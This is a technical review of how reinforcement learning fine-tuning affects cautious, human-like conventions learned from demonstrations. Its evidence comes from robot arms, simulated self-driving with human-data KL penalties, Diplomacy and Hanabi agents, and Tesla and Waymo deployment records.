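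Evidence from recent robot policies is mixed. FORCE includes a warm-up stage in which the robot collects a few runs of its own, and the value function is trained on them before the main practice begins. In simulated tests, performance dropped at the start of practice when Zhang and colleagues left this stage out. They attribute the drop to the value function, which had been trained only on demonstrations and was inaccurate in the situations the robot got into.

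*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) found no such loss when a VLA trained on demonstrations continued training with reinforcement learning alone. In simulated tests on conditions the VLA hadn't practiced, success rose from 74% to 78% with unfamiliar visuals, from 60% to 69% with unfamiliar objects or instructions, and from 46% to 51% with unfamiliar positions and movements. The training changed only a small set of added parameters and left the original VLA unchanged, which may have limited forgetting. But the demonstrations came from a motion-planning program and the tests measured only success, so the result doesn't show whether a human style of movement would have survived.

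### Errors worth losing

Policies learn some behaviors from demonstrations that make them less safe, and reinforcement learning can remove these behaviors. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared two policies that put objects into containers in simulation. One was cloned from 16,000 demonstrations, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning after a short warm-up on 140. They did about equally well on familiar scenes, but the second policy's success rate was 42.6% higher with unfamiliar objects and tables.

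The cloned policy made mistakes that would be alarming near a person. It kept trying to grasp an unfamiliar object it was already holding, and when an object moved partway through a run, it kept moving toward the old position. The policy trained with reinforcement learning had learned to recover from moved objects and failed grasps, probably because it had often failed during practice. The cloned policy had seen few examples of failure and recovery, since its demonstrations came from a motion planner. Human operators make and correct more mistakes, so their demonstrations might have narrowed the gap between the two policies.

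The reinforcement-learning policy recovered better than the cloned policy, and its more varied movement in training probably helped. Its arm moved through a larger part of the workspace and turned its gripper at more angles, while the cloned policy stayed near the planner's paths. With someone at the table, this variety could be a hazard, because it would take the arm to places where no demonstrator had moved it.

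Practice can also remove a specific fault. Amin and colleagues chose to lay out a T-shirt in a way that often led their policy to fold it with the collar facing down. They counted those runs as failures, and after two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The same approach could reduce hard placements or close passes if raters marked them as failures.

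Greater reliability may prevent many accidents, since failed runs tend to be less safe. In SafeVLA-Bench, 58% of failed runs and 22% of successful runs were unsafe. If those rates had applied throughout to the robot in FORCE, practice would have reduced its share of unsafe runs from about 42% to 23%. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates come from other robots and tasks. If practice made successful runs faster and rougher, more than 22% of them would also be unsafe.

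### Holding on to demonstrated behavior

After each round of practice, RECAP discards the latest policy and trains a new one from the pretrained version, using all the data collected so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift over several rounds. Restarting stops small changes to the network from accumulating, but each new policy still learns from the labeled runs of earlier ones, so if fast drops have the positive label, the new policy will learn to drop the glass too.

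A KL penalty protects behavior in different situations than *demonstration replay*, in which the policy keeps training on old demonstrations while it practices. Engineers usually apply the KL penalty to situations that the robot meets in practice. If nobody sits at the table during practice, the penalty does not measure changes in how the policy would act near a person. Replay can include recordings with people in them, so it can preserve the robot's response to a seated person even when no one is present during practice.

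Wołczyk and colleagues found that a simulated arm completed all four tasks 80% of the time when its training replayed situations from pretraining. A KL penalty on the situations the arm met during reinforcement learning failed, because it also held the policy to its poor behavior on the two tasks it hadn't learned yet. In the game NetHack, where the policy had learned from a bot that played the whole game, the KL penalty worked better than replay.

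Engineers often remove these protections before training ends. Poyarkov and colleagues used either a KL penalty or demonstration replay at full strength for the first 100,000 steps, faded it out by step 300,000, and trained without it for the remaining 700,000. With the fading penalty, the policy succeeded in 93% of familiar scenes and 77% of unfamiliar ones. Keeping the penalty at full strength lowered these rates to 86% and 75%. Without any penalty, the robot needed twice as much practice to match the best result. The demonstrations therefore sped up learning without constraining the policy for most of the training.

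Their penalty also ran in the opposite direction from the one in the worked example of the glass. It averaged over the actions of the reference policy rather than those of the new one:

$$\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

As before, $q$ is the reference policy and $p$ the new one. This sum grows without limit as the new policy's probability of a demonstrated action approaches zero, so while this penalty applies, a reward can make gentle placement rare but can't eliminate it. With the earlier version, the penalty for abandoning gentle placement completely was finite, so a robot could do so.

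Replaying stored runs protects human habits only if those runs still come from people. In FORCE, half of each training batch comes from a collection that begins with demonstrations, but the robot adds its own successful runs as it practices. Wang and colleagues did the same in their drawer study, but they treated shorter runs as better and kept only successes no longer than the longest original demonstration. A run in which the robot waited for someone to move their hand might exceed that limit and be left out. To preserve caution, engineers could keep a separate set of recordings with people nearby and replay it until the end of training.

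### Small adjustments and human corrections

Another approach leaves the demonstration-trained policy unchanged and trains a small second network to adjust its actions. *ForceRFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such a *residual policy* on a real arm with a wrist force sensor. The second network could shift each commanded position by at most 1 millimeter along each axis and half a degree around it. It learned from successes, failures, and corrections an operator made by taking over the arm.

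| Training | Inserting a plug | Putting a ring on a peg | Wiping a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, with force input | 12 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Adjustments learned from human corrections | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Adjustments learned from corrections and reward | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The robot needed only 30 minutes of data collection and training per task. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but training discounted it by 1% per decision, at ten decisions a second, so finishing four seconds sooner raised the discounted reward by about 49%. The limit on adjustments gave the robot little room to speed up, because a millimeter is enough to line up a plug but hardly changes the arm's speed or route. The second network also didn't control the gripper, so practice couldn't change how far the gripper closed.

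The same limit stops the robot from learning larger corrections for safety. If an operator pulls the arm 10 centimeters away from someone's hand, training reduces the correction to the permitted millimeter. A residual policy of this kind mostly preserves how carefully or carelessly the original policy moves the robot.

RECAP puts no such limit on human corrections. It labels every correction "positive", however long it took. If an operator stopped the arm because a child had come close, the policy would learn that stopping was a good action, despite the penalty for each step. Corrections are therefore a promising way to teach caution during reinforcement learning. They can also make up a large part of the data, as in the espresso task, where the team collected 429 runs with corrections and 414 without.

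But operators mostly stepped in to prevent or fix mistakes, and Amin and colleagues don't expect corrections to improve subtler things such as overall speed. Taking over disrupts the run, and even experts don't do it consistently. The laundry robot became difficult to correct as it approached the speed of an expert operator. A faster arm also gives the operator less time to protect someone.

ForceRFT has a safeguard against the robot learning to rely on the operator. If the robot succeeds after a person has taken over, its actions before the takeover get no credit. Otherwise the robot might learn that a careless approach works because somebody always rescues it.

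### Charging for collisions

The most direct remedy is to include safety in the goal. *Constrained reinforcement learning* gives each run a cost as well as a reward, and looks for the policy with

$$\text{the highest average reward, subject to average cost}\ \le\ d$$

where $d$ is a limit set by the engineer. SafeVLA applies this idea to VLAs. *SafeDojo* (2026) adds a way to practice without real collisions: a video model predicts what the camera would see if the robot carried out its proposed actions. One network scores the predicted images for success, and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest chances.

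The system imagines 16 runs from the same starting scene and compares each with the group. It then computes

$$A^{\text{safe}}=A^{\text{reward}}-\eta\,A^{\text{cost}}$$

where the two terms on the right measure how many standard deviations a run's reward and cost are above the group average. Training makes runs with a positive $A^{\text{safe}}$ more likely. The weight $\eta$ adjusts itself after each batch:

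$$\eta\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \eta+0.05\,(\text{average cost}-0.2)\big)$$

Suppose the weight $\eta$ starts at zero and the average cost stays at 0.5. The weight rises by 0.015 per update and passes 1 after 67 updates. From that point, training discourages a run that is one standard deviation better at the task but one standard deviation more likely to hit something. Once the average cost falls below 0.2, the weight shrinks again. The method therefore keeps collision risk within a budget but does not rule out collisions.

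The experiments compared *SafeDojo* with six alternatives, including plain imitation, reinforcement learning with only a task reward, SafeVLA and a safety filter. All were based on the same VLA and the same collision-free demonstrations. In simulated scenes with an obstacle near the target, *SafeDojo*'s rate of completing the task without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, and so at least that much higher than plain imitation's. In scenes with the obstacle further along the arm's path, which it hadn't trained on, it did only about as well as the best method that practices without a video model. On a real arm, it had the highest average rate of safe success across five tasks.

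*SafeDojo* needed many examples of collisions to learn what to avoid. For each group of four tasks, it used 750 simulated runs with a collision and 750 without. Careful human demonstrators can't supply the collision examples because their recordings don't contain any. *SafeDojo* also used no KL penalty, so the demonstrations affected the final policy mainly through its starting point.

Its cost, like the safety filters, covers only contact, not closeness to people. An engineer could add a cost for coming closer than a chosen distance, and human recordings could help set that distance, for example by showing how much room people usually leave when they carry a drink past someone. The robot's caution would then come from people, but through an engineer who measured it and added it to the training goal.

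### Comparing manner before and after practice

None of these robot studies reports contact force or distance from people before and after reinforcement learning. Several measure time, and a few count some kinds of contact.

| Study | Measure of time | Measure of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, RECAP | Successful runs per hour | Spills and drops, as failures |
| Zhang and colleagues, FORCE | Steps per run | None |
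| Wang and colleagues, simulated drawers and windows | Steps in the fastest runs | None |
| Liu and colleagues | None | None |
| Poyarkov and colleagues | None | None |
| Wang and colleagues, ForceRFT | A time limit for success | Emergency stops, as failures |
| *SafeDojo* | Steps per run | Collisions, and steps spent in contact |

The number of steps a robot takes to finish a task is a poor measure of how fast it moves. It may need fewer steps because it grasps a glass on the first attempt, or because it moves the glass too fast near a person. SafeVLA-Bench measured force, but it doesn't provide a clean comparison from before and after reinforcement learning.

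Researchers could measure how fine-tuning changes a robot's movements much better with equipment they already have. The arms that Amin and colleagues used report their joint positions, which can be used to calculate how fast the hands moved. ForceRFT's robot measures the force at its wrist throughout every run. Researchers could start the original and fine-tuned policies from the same positions, with a dummy in the chair, and compare only runs in which both deliver the glass. If the fine-tuned arm slowed down less near the dummy, they could repeat the training without any reward for speed. If the arm then slowed down as much as it did under the original policy, the speed reward had caused the change. If it still slowed down less, it had probably lost the habit because nobody sat in the chair during practice.

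## Experiments on keeping human conventions in simulated driving and games

A reward that penalizes collisions often doesn't favor one convention for avoiding them over another. When a robot and a person at a table reach for the same spot, the reward for delivering a glass without touching anyone is the same whichever of them waits. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in games and simulated driving, where they can run huge numbers of encounters and see which solution an agent picks.

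### Solutions that people don't use

Agents in these studies usually learn by *self-play*, reinforcement learning with copies of the same policy in every role. Self-play works very well for two-player games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because it leads toward strategies that no opponent can exploit. It offers no such guarantee when players have to cooperate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since agents that develop their own way of communicating would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

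Suppose a car on a main road and a car on a side road meet at a junction, and each earns 1 if exactly one of them goes. Let $x$ be the share of side-road cars that wait. A main-road car earns $x$ on average by going and $1-x$ by waiting. When $x$ is 0.5, the two choices earn the same on average, and a chance shift toward either one grows as the cars adapt to each other.

A KL penalty toward a policy that imitates people can break this tie. If human drivers on the main road go 90% of the time, the earlier formula for the best policy under such a penalty gives

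$$\text{odds of going}=9\,e^{(2x-1)/\beta}$$

At $x=0.5$ the odds of going are 9 to 1, however weak the penalty. But if the side-road cars have already learned never to wait, $x$ is 0, and with $\beta=0.2$ the odds fall to 0.06 to 1. In this simple model, a little human influence can decide which convention the copies adopt, but it can't easily reverse one they have already adopted.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. The reward covered goals such as reaching waypoints, avoiding collisions and staying in lane, but not who should give way. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other behind a yield line. The cars reliably settled who went first and never collided, but they didn't follow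 the traffic code, since the main-road car gave way in 59% of the tests. When the researchers hid the yield line from the policy, only one outcome changed.

The same policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, the policy usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it passed in front. Passing close behind someone avoids a collision and saves time, though it would probably alarm the pedestrian.

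In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found that driving policies trained by self-play caused almost no collisions with copies of themselves, but about ten times as many with cars that followed a simple rule-based driver model. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. Among the rule-based cars, a policy with reward settings chosen to make it cautious collided slightly more often than one with normal settings. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to its hesitation in dense traffic, so caution may cause accidents if other drivers don't expect it.

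Engineers can also supply conventions without recordings of people. GigaFlow, a very large self-play project, produced fairly natural driving with a reward made of nine hand-tuned terms. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used a written instruction to steer an agent toward one of several equally good strategies, which made the agent easier for people to work with. But in both approaches, somebody has to identify the desired behavior and describe it in a formula or in words. With human data, an agent could in principle learn conventions that nobody has thought to describe.

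### Diplomacy and Hanabi

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players need each other's help, although only one can win outright. Jacob and colleagues studied a version in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. They developed piKL, which searches for high-scoring moves with a KL penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human games. With a fairly strong penalty, piKL predicted human moves as well as the clone did, and its average score was 1.4 times the clone's.

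Bakhtin and colleagues then added the penalty to self-play training and held a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people. Two programs trained this way ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, a program trained by self-play from scratch, ranked 32nd, although its training method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy. The programs also used different search methods, so the rankings don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

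Starting training from a human-like policy wasn't enough to keep its conventions. When Bakhtin and colleagues ran self-play from a policy cloned from people without the penalty, it got worse at predicting human moves during training. Minecraft agents trained without a KL penalty similarly lost skills they had learned from people.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and exchange a limited number of hints. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an agent that used human games and KL penalties at several stages. With expert human partners, it averaged 22.23 points out of 25, compared with 21.21 for a simpler agent. The difference could be due to chance ($p=0.097$). The simpler agent was also trained with a model of human play, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value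 of human data.

In another of their experiments, expert players averaged 23.14 points with other experts but 19.29 with the agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts follow a few well-known sets of conventions, and that the training games came from a website where few experts play. An agent trained on human data therefore learns the conventions of the people who supplied it, and other people may have different ones. A more recent Hanabi benchmark, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), concludes that new techniques are needed to make good use of limited human data.

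### Thirty minutes of human driving

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving, then trained simulated cars through self-play with a penalty for deviating from that policy. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise, and a crash ended the run. In unfamiliar scenes with replayed human traffic, the penalty reduced collisions from 27.3% of runs to 14.65%. *SPACeR* (2025) replaced the small cloned policy with a large model of human driving.

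In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used far more simulated practice and varied the amount of human data. The simulated scenes came from Waymo's nine-second recordings of real traffic. Every car had to reach its real counterpart's final position in the recording. The reward was 1 for getting there, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

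The team first cloned policies from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving, all by expert human drivers at the wheel of Waymo's recording cars. They then trained a new policy from scratch by self-play, with the loss

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{RL}}+0.075\times\underset{\text{situations visited}}{\text{average}}\ \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

where $q$ is the cloned policy and $p$ the new one. As with the penalty that Poyarkov and colleagues used for robots, the new policy can make a human action rare but can't eliminate it. Its strength stayed the same throughout training. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

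In the main test, the policy drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving toward that vehicle. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
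| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation only | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a policy that imitated the whole dataset. A policy that imitated only those 30 minutes caused collisions in 12.5% of runs. The small differences between using 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of data could be due to chance.

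The cloned policy was useful even when it drove poorly. The one trained on 30 minutes of data reached its destination safely in only 37% of scenes with replayed traffic. The final policy learned to drive through self-play, and the clone mainly influenced which of the many workable ways of driving the final policy learned.

The figure of 30 minutes excludes some of the human input, because self-play also used the maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With scenes from only ten recordings, the policy with 30 minutes of driving data caused collisions in 14% of runs. The destinations contain some information about how people drove, since a driver who waited at a junction for nine seconds would have a destination before the junction. That information can't explain the benefit of the penalty, because the policy without human driving data had the same kind of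 information.

The penalty made cars leave the road about twice as often, which offset roughly half of the fall in at-fault collisions. Errors in the recordings may partly explain this. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human driving using the simulator's fixed list of actions, the cars left the road in 1.2% of scenes, mostly because of small errors in the data and in its conversion to those actions. In the 2024 study, replayed human driving left the road in more than 12% of scenes, and the penalty raised the off-road rate from 7.0% to 9.25%. In both studies, the final policy left the road less often than its cloned reference, so reinforcement learning corrected many of these errors but probably not all.

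### Convention or slower driving

The penalty also slowed the cars, which took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for self-play alone. The reward had no term for speed, but training discounted it by 1% per step of a tenth of a second, so arriving 26 steps later reduced its value by about 23%. The human data therefore kept the cars slower despite a considerable incentive to hurry.

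Slower driving could account for much of the improved safety without any change in convention. For example, collisions were less severe, with the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. Collisions between copies of the same car also fell, from 1.0% to 0.2% of runs with 30 minutes of data. Copies already share a convention, whether or not people use it, so this improvement can't come from matching human conventions.

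Other results do suggest that the cars became more compatible with people in particular. Without the penalty, the at-fault collision rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher with replayed people than with copies, a gap that shrank to about 0.2 points with the penalty. The cars also followed human routes more closely, with an average sideways error of 1.3 meters instead of 2.4.

In Cornelisse and colleagues' published videos, cars trained with the penalty keep larger gaps, avoid cutting in and yield more at junctions than cars trained without it. One car waits for traffic to pass where a car trained without human data drives through narrow gaps. This is the most direct evidence about conventions, but the team judged it from selected videos and didn't count how often cars yielded. They could count this with tests like those of Sisask and colleagues, and add a policy trained without human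 data but required to drive at the human pace. If that policy yielded at the wrong junctions, slowness alone would not explain the human-like yielding.

### Traffic that doesn't react

Replayed drivers can't respond to the car, so they may run into it when it drives slowly, where a real driver would have braked. This may be why collisions that weren't the car's fault rose from 0.6% without human data to 1.3% with 30 minutes of it, though they were back to 0.6% with 30 hours. Replay also tests only the car's side of a convention. The car can learn to wait for a driver who went first in the recording, but that driver will never notice the car waiting, wave it through or hesitate because the car's intentions are unclear.

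The team also tested the penalty in 200 especially busy scenes with rule-based cars that brake to keep a safe distance. When the other cars in these scenes replayed recorded human driving, the penalty lowered the at-fault collision rate from 4.9% to between 2.1% and 3.0%, depending on the amount of human data. With the rule-based cars, the rate fell from 3.8% to between 2.2% and 3.6%, a smaller and less consistent improvement. The rule-based cars' braking may prevent some collisions that pushy driving would otherwise cause, or human conventions may help less around cars that don't follow them. A test with people driving the other cars in a simulator could show which explanation is right.

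### From the road to the table

The driving study partly supports using human demonstrations to train robots that handle objects near people. It shows that a small amount of human data can influence behavior even after a very large amount of reinforcement learning, and that the data can come from people driving normally. A KL penalty toward careful human demonstrations might similarly help a robot carrying a full glass at a table, but several conditions that helped the cars would be absent there.

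The cars' reward already penalized collisions, so the human data only had to influence how the cars avoided them. Even in the 2024 study, which had no separate penalty for collisions, a crash ended the run and the car lost its reward. But a robot that brushes the sitter's sleeve usually still delivers the glass and gets the full reward. Only the human data would then encourage the robot to keep clear, and a reward for speed could easily outweigh that influence, as with the dropped glass.

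Thirty minutes of driving also contains unusually many examples of shared conventions, because drivers constantly keep to a lane, follow at a distance and take turns. Recordings of manual work, such as HubEgo-100K, seem to contain far fewer examples of people sharing a space. In 30 minutes of ordinary table-clearing, two people might never reach for the same spot.

Table conventions probably also vary more than driving conventions. Traffic laws and road markings make driving fairly uniform within a country, while one family may pass dishes around and another may let everyone reach. Local habits could still be a problem for cars. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a new city's map to adapt a driving policy without recordings of people driving there, but a map doesn't show whether local drivers let others merge. A household robot would learn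 even less from a floor plan about who gets served first.

Self-play is also harder to set up for a robot. A simulated car can practice with copies of itself because the other road users are mostly cars, and a computer controls the same steering and pedals as a person. A robot arm works with a sitter, who has a different body, can be hurt, and may lean in to talk while the arm is moving. Engineers would need a simulated person who reacts realistically, or a great deal of practice with real people.

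### A matching experiment with a robot arm

The waste-sorting table of Song and colleagues would suit a similar experiment because a robot and a person already reach into the same space there. Researchers could record 30 minutes of two people sorting together, with one person's hand restricted to movements the robot can make. Whenever both people reached for the bin, the person nearer to it would go first in half of the recordings and wait in the other half. The two halves should match in speed and distance, so that the convention is the only difference.

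The team would clone one policy from each half of the recordings, then train one robot in simulation with each clone as its reference policy. Both robots would get the same reward, 1 for each item sorted and −1 for touching the person, so if they ended up with opposite conventions, the difference must have come from the recordings. A third robot would train without human data but with its speed limited to the human pace, to separate the effect of the convention from the effect of moving slowly. This experiment would be harder to run for driving, because few people would agree to reverse the right of way on a real road.

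The researchers should repeat each training run several times, because self-play can settle on a convention by chance. If robots trained without human data gave way in some runs and went first in others, while those trained with it always followed their demonstrators, this would show that the human data determined which of the equally good solutions the robots learned. The researchers could then repeat the experiment without the −1 penalty for contact. If the robots still took turns but came closer to people's hands, they would have learned the convention from the recordings but not enough of the caution.

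The final test should use real people who can react and who don't know which robot they are working with. The team would count who goes first and how often both sides hesitate, and measure how close the arm comes to a hand and how fast it is moving at the time. Comparing robots by who goes first takes far fewer trials than comparing them by collisions. About 40 encounters per robot would usually be enough to distinguish a robot that gives way half the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Distinguishing collision rates of 2.1% and 0.7%, as in the driving study, would take about 1,100 runs per robot.

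## Evidence from self-driving cars and robots in use

Traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, but drivers often slow down and roll through. In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk's explanation that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs and had learned from videos of people driving Teslas.

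At one stop sign the car slowed down, crossed the painted line and kept going. Ashok Elluswamy, who was also in the car, said only 0.5% of people actually stop. According to Musk, Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. One rolled stop could have been an ordinary error, but Tesla evidently expected that a policy copying drivers would break this rule without the special training.

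The 0.5% figure is ambiguous. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, it is the share of drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs. If every driver stopped fully at nine signs out of ten, only about 0.5% would stop fully at all of 50 signs, and a policy that copied them would usually obey the law. If 0.5% is instead the share of approaches that end in a full stop, the policy would stop fully at about one sign in 200. Musk's remark that people usually creep through at a few miles an hour fits the second reading better.

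### Choosing which drivers to copy

Neither account explains how Tesla chose its training examples. The simplest method would be to keep only recordings of full stops. If one approach in 200 ends in a full stop, a million recorded approaches would yield 5,000 examples. Tesla could instead keep all the recordings and give full stops more weight, but each full stop would need about 1,800 times the weight of any other recording for full stops to make up 90% of the total weight.

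Either method could cause causal confusion. Many drivers who stop fully probably do so because another car is coming, so few of the selected recordings would show an empty junction. The policy might then learn to stop for the other car instead of the sign.

New recordings could solve this problem, because a trained driver can stop at every sign even when no one is coming. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety evidence for European regulators, describes "Golden Manual" data, which trained drivers record to improve the system. They had driven almost two million miles in Europe for this purpose. Tesla doesn't specify whether it used such recordings to correct the rolling stops.

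Stop signs were still a relative weakness when Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. The cars passed 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests, compared with 99.2% of tests at intersections and 99.7% at crosswalks. Of the 24 types of test, only staying out of bus lanes had a lower pass rate. Human drivers often don't follow either rule strictly, so FSD may have kept habits it learned from them despite the special training. But the cars also passed only 94% of highway-exit tests, which no common bad habit obviously explains. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver took over, and Tesla doesn't give the reasons for the takeovers.

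Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD keep another human habit, exceeding the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic is moving faster. To support the request, it analyzed 680 moments when cars were already over the detected limit, and found that in 98% of them the car was going no faster than the median nearby vehicle. The analysis doesn't measure how often FSD speeds. Tesla says the feature partly corrects for misread limits. The feature also works by raising a maximum speed setting, so the resulting speeds don't come from imitation alone.

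### Habits from programmers and labelers

Tesla's February 2022 recall of a rolling-stop feature is not evidence about imitation, because Tesla chose to offer the behavior and engineers programmed it. A pedestrian, though, would have seen little difference between a programmed rolling stop in 2021 and a learned one in 2023. Under the older software, owners could choose a "chill", "average" or "assertive" driving profile, and the last two allowed rolling stops, according to Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022). The feature let cars pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 miles an hour, according to the federal safety agency's figure given in Observational Epidemiology (2022), a blog that collected journalists' posts about the recall.

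Human conventions can also enter a driving system through the people who label its training videos. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla workers who labeled such videos. Some said they were told to ignore signs banning U-turns or right turns on red, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* and Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*. One former worker thought Tesla wanted the system to drive "like a human would, not a robot that’s just following the rules".

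If these accounts are accurate, an illegal turn could come from the drivers in the videos or from an instruction to the labelers, and an observer couldn't tell which from the turn alone. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026), based on a Reuters investigation, reports that engineers and managers treated speeding as a low priority. Speeding could therefore also have either of two causes: the car might speed because people do, or because nobody made correcting it a priority.

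Tesla's labelers also worked on videos of crashes and near misses, a job that Carrier Management (2026) attributes to a "trauma team". Robot datasets rarely include such material. The videos could teach a car what to avoid, but neither article explains how Tesla used them in training.

### Federal investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has collected many reports of FSD breaking traffic laws. The first row of the table comes from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the second from its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) and the third from its *ODI Resume* (2026). The first two rows concern the same investigation, so their counts overlap.

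| Date and step | Alleged behavior | Vehicles | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2025: opened a preliminary evaluation | Running red lights, entering opposing lanes, misusing turn lanes | About 2.88 million with FSD | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries |
| December 3, 2025: sent Tesla questions | The same, plus violations at railroad crossings | All US Teslas with FSD | 62 complaints, 14 reports under a crash-reporting order, 4 media reports |
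| October 9, 2026: opened a review of a petition | Speeding in active school zones | About 1,000 robotaxis | 4 incidents, no crashes |

None of the three documents traces a violation to human driving data. A preliminary evaluation is an early stage of an investigation, and in the third case NHTSA had yet to decide whether to grant the petition for one. In its December letter, the agency asked Tesla how FSD works and what caused the violations, but didn't ask specifically about training data. Answers were due by January 19, 2026. Tesla could request confidential treatment for them, so the public might not learn of any link to human driving that the company found. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise a similar problem with redacted federal crash records.

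In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped fully and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red, which drivers rarely do on purpose. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Repeated failures in one place suggest that the cars were misreading something there.

Crossing a double yellow line is harder to interpret. Elluswamy gave briefly entering an empty oncoming lane as an example of learned judgment, so some of these incidents may be cases of the cars copying human habits. Others, such as turning onto a road past wrong-way signs, look more like mistakes.

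Speeding in school zones is the best candidate for a habit inherited from human drivers, because so many of them do it. But a car could also speed because it failed to detect the sign or recognize that the school zone was active. Copying would be a likely explanation if the robotaxis sped mainly on streets where local drivers do, while a failure to detect the sign would be more likely if they sped wherever trees partly hid it.

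### Crash rates without a fair comparison

Tesla reports that cars using FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven by people with active safety features on. FSD also accelerates harshly 83% to 95% less often. Harsh acceleration is a direct measure of driving style, so this difference suggests that a policy can drive more gently than the average Tesla owner. Training on unusually good drivers could have this effect.

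However, owners choose when to turn FSD on. Tesla acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that the comparison doesn't establish cause. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing the Reuters investigation, told NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have used misleading and incomplete safety statistics to promote FSD.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the software and its supervising driver together. The driver can prevent a crash that FSD would have caused, but can also cause one. In July 2026, federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Counting every crash in which FSD was recently active would blame the policy for some decisions that drivers made.

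To find out what a car learned from people, engineers would have to train two versions of the same software on different drivers and run both on the same roads. Cornelisse and colleagues could vary the human data in simulation because they controlled all the training. Tesla could run this comparison with its own data, perhaps first in simulation, but outsiders can't.

### Assertive driving at Waymo

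In 2025, passengers and journalists in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's driverless taxis had become more assertive. The company said it had made this change deliberately to help the cars cope with busy traffic. Assertive driving isn't necessarily less safe, since hesitation seemed to cause some of the collisions in the simulations by Distelzweig and colleagues.

Without knowing what Waymo changed, we can't treat its cars' more assertive driving as evidence that they learned from local drivers. Waymo has recordings of people driving, including those that Cornelisse and colleagues used, but engineers could get the same result by changing a reward or shortening the gap the car needs before it merges.

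Waymo uses models of human driving for other purposes too. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company built a virtual driver called ReD to help its cars avoid accidents. Engineers could use such a model as a benchmark for the cars or to make simulated traffic more realistic. Either use could affect how the cars drive without the cars copying the model's actions.

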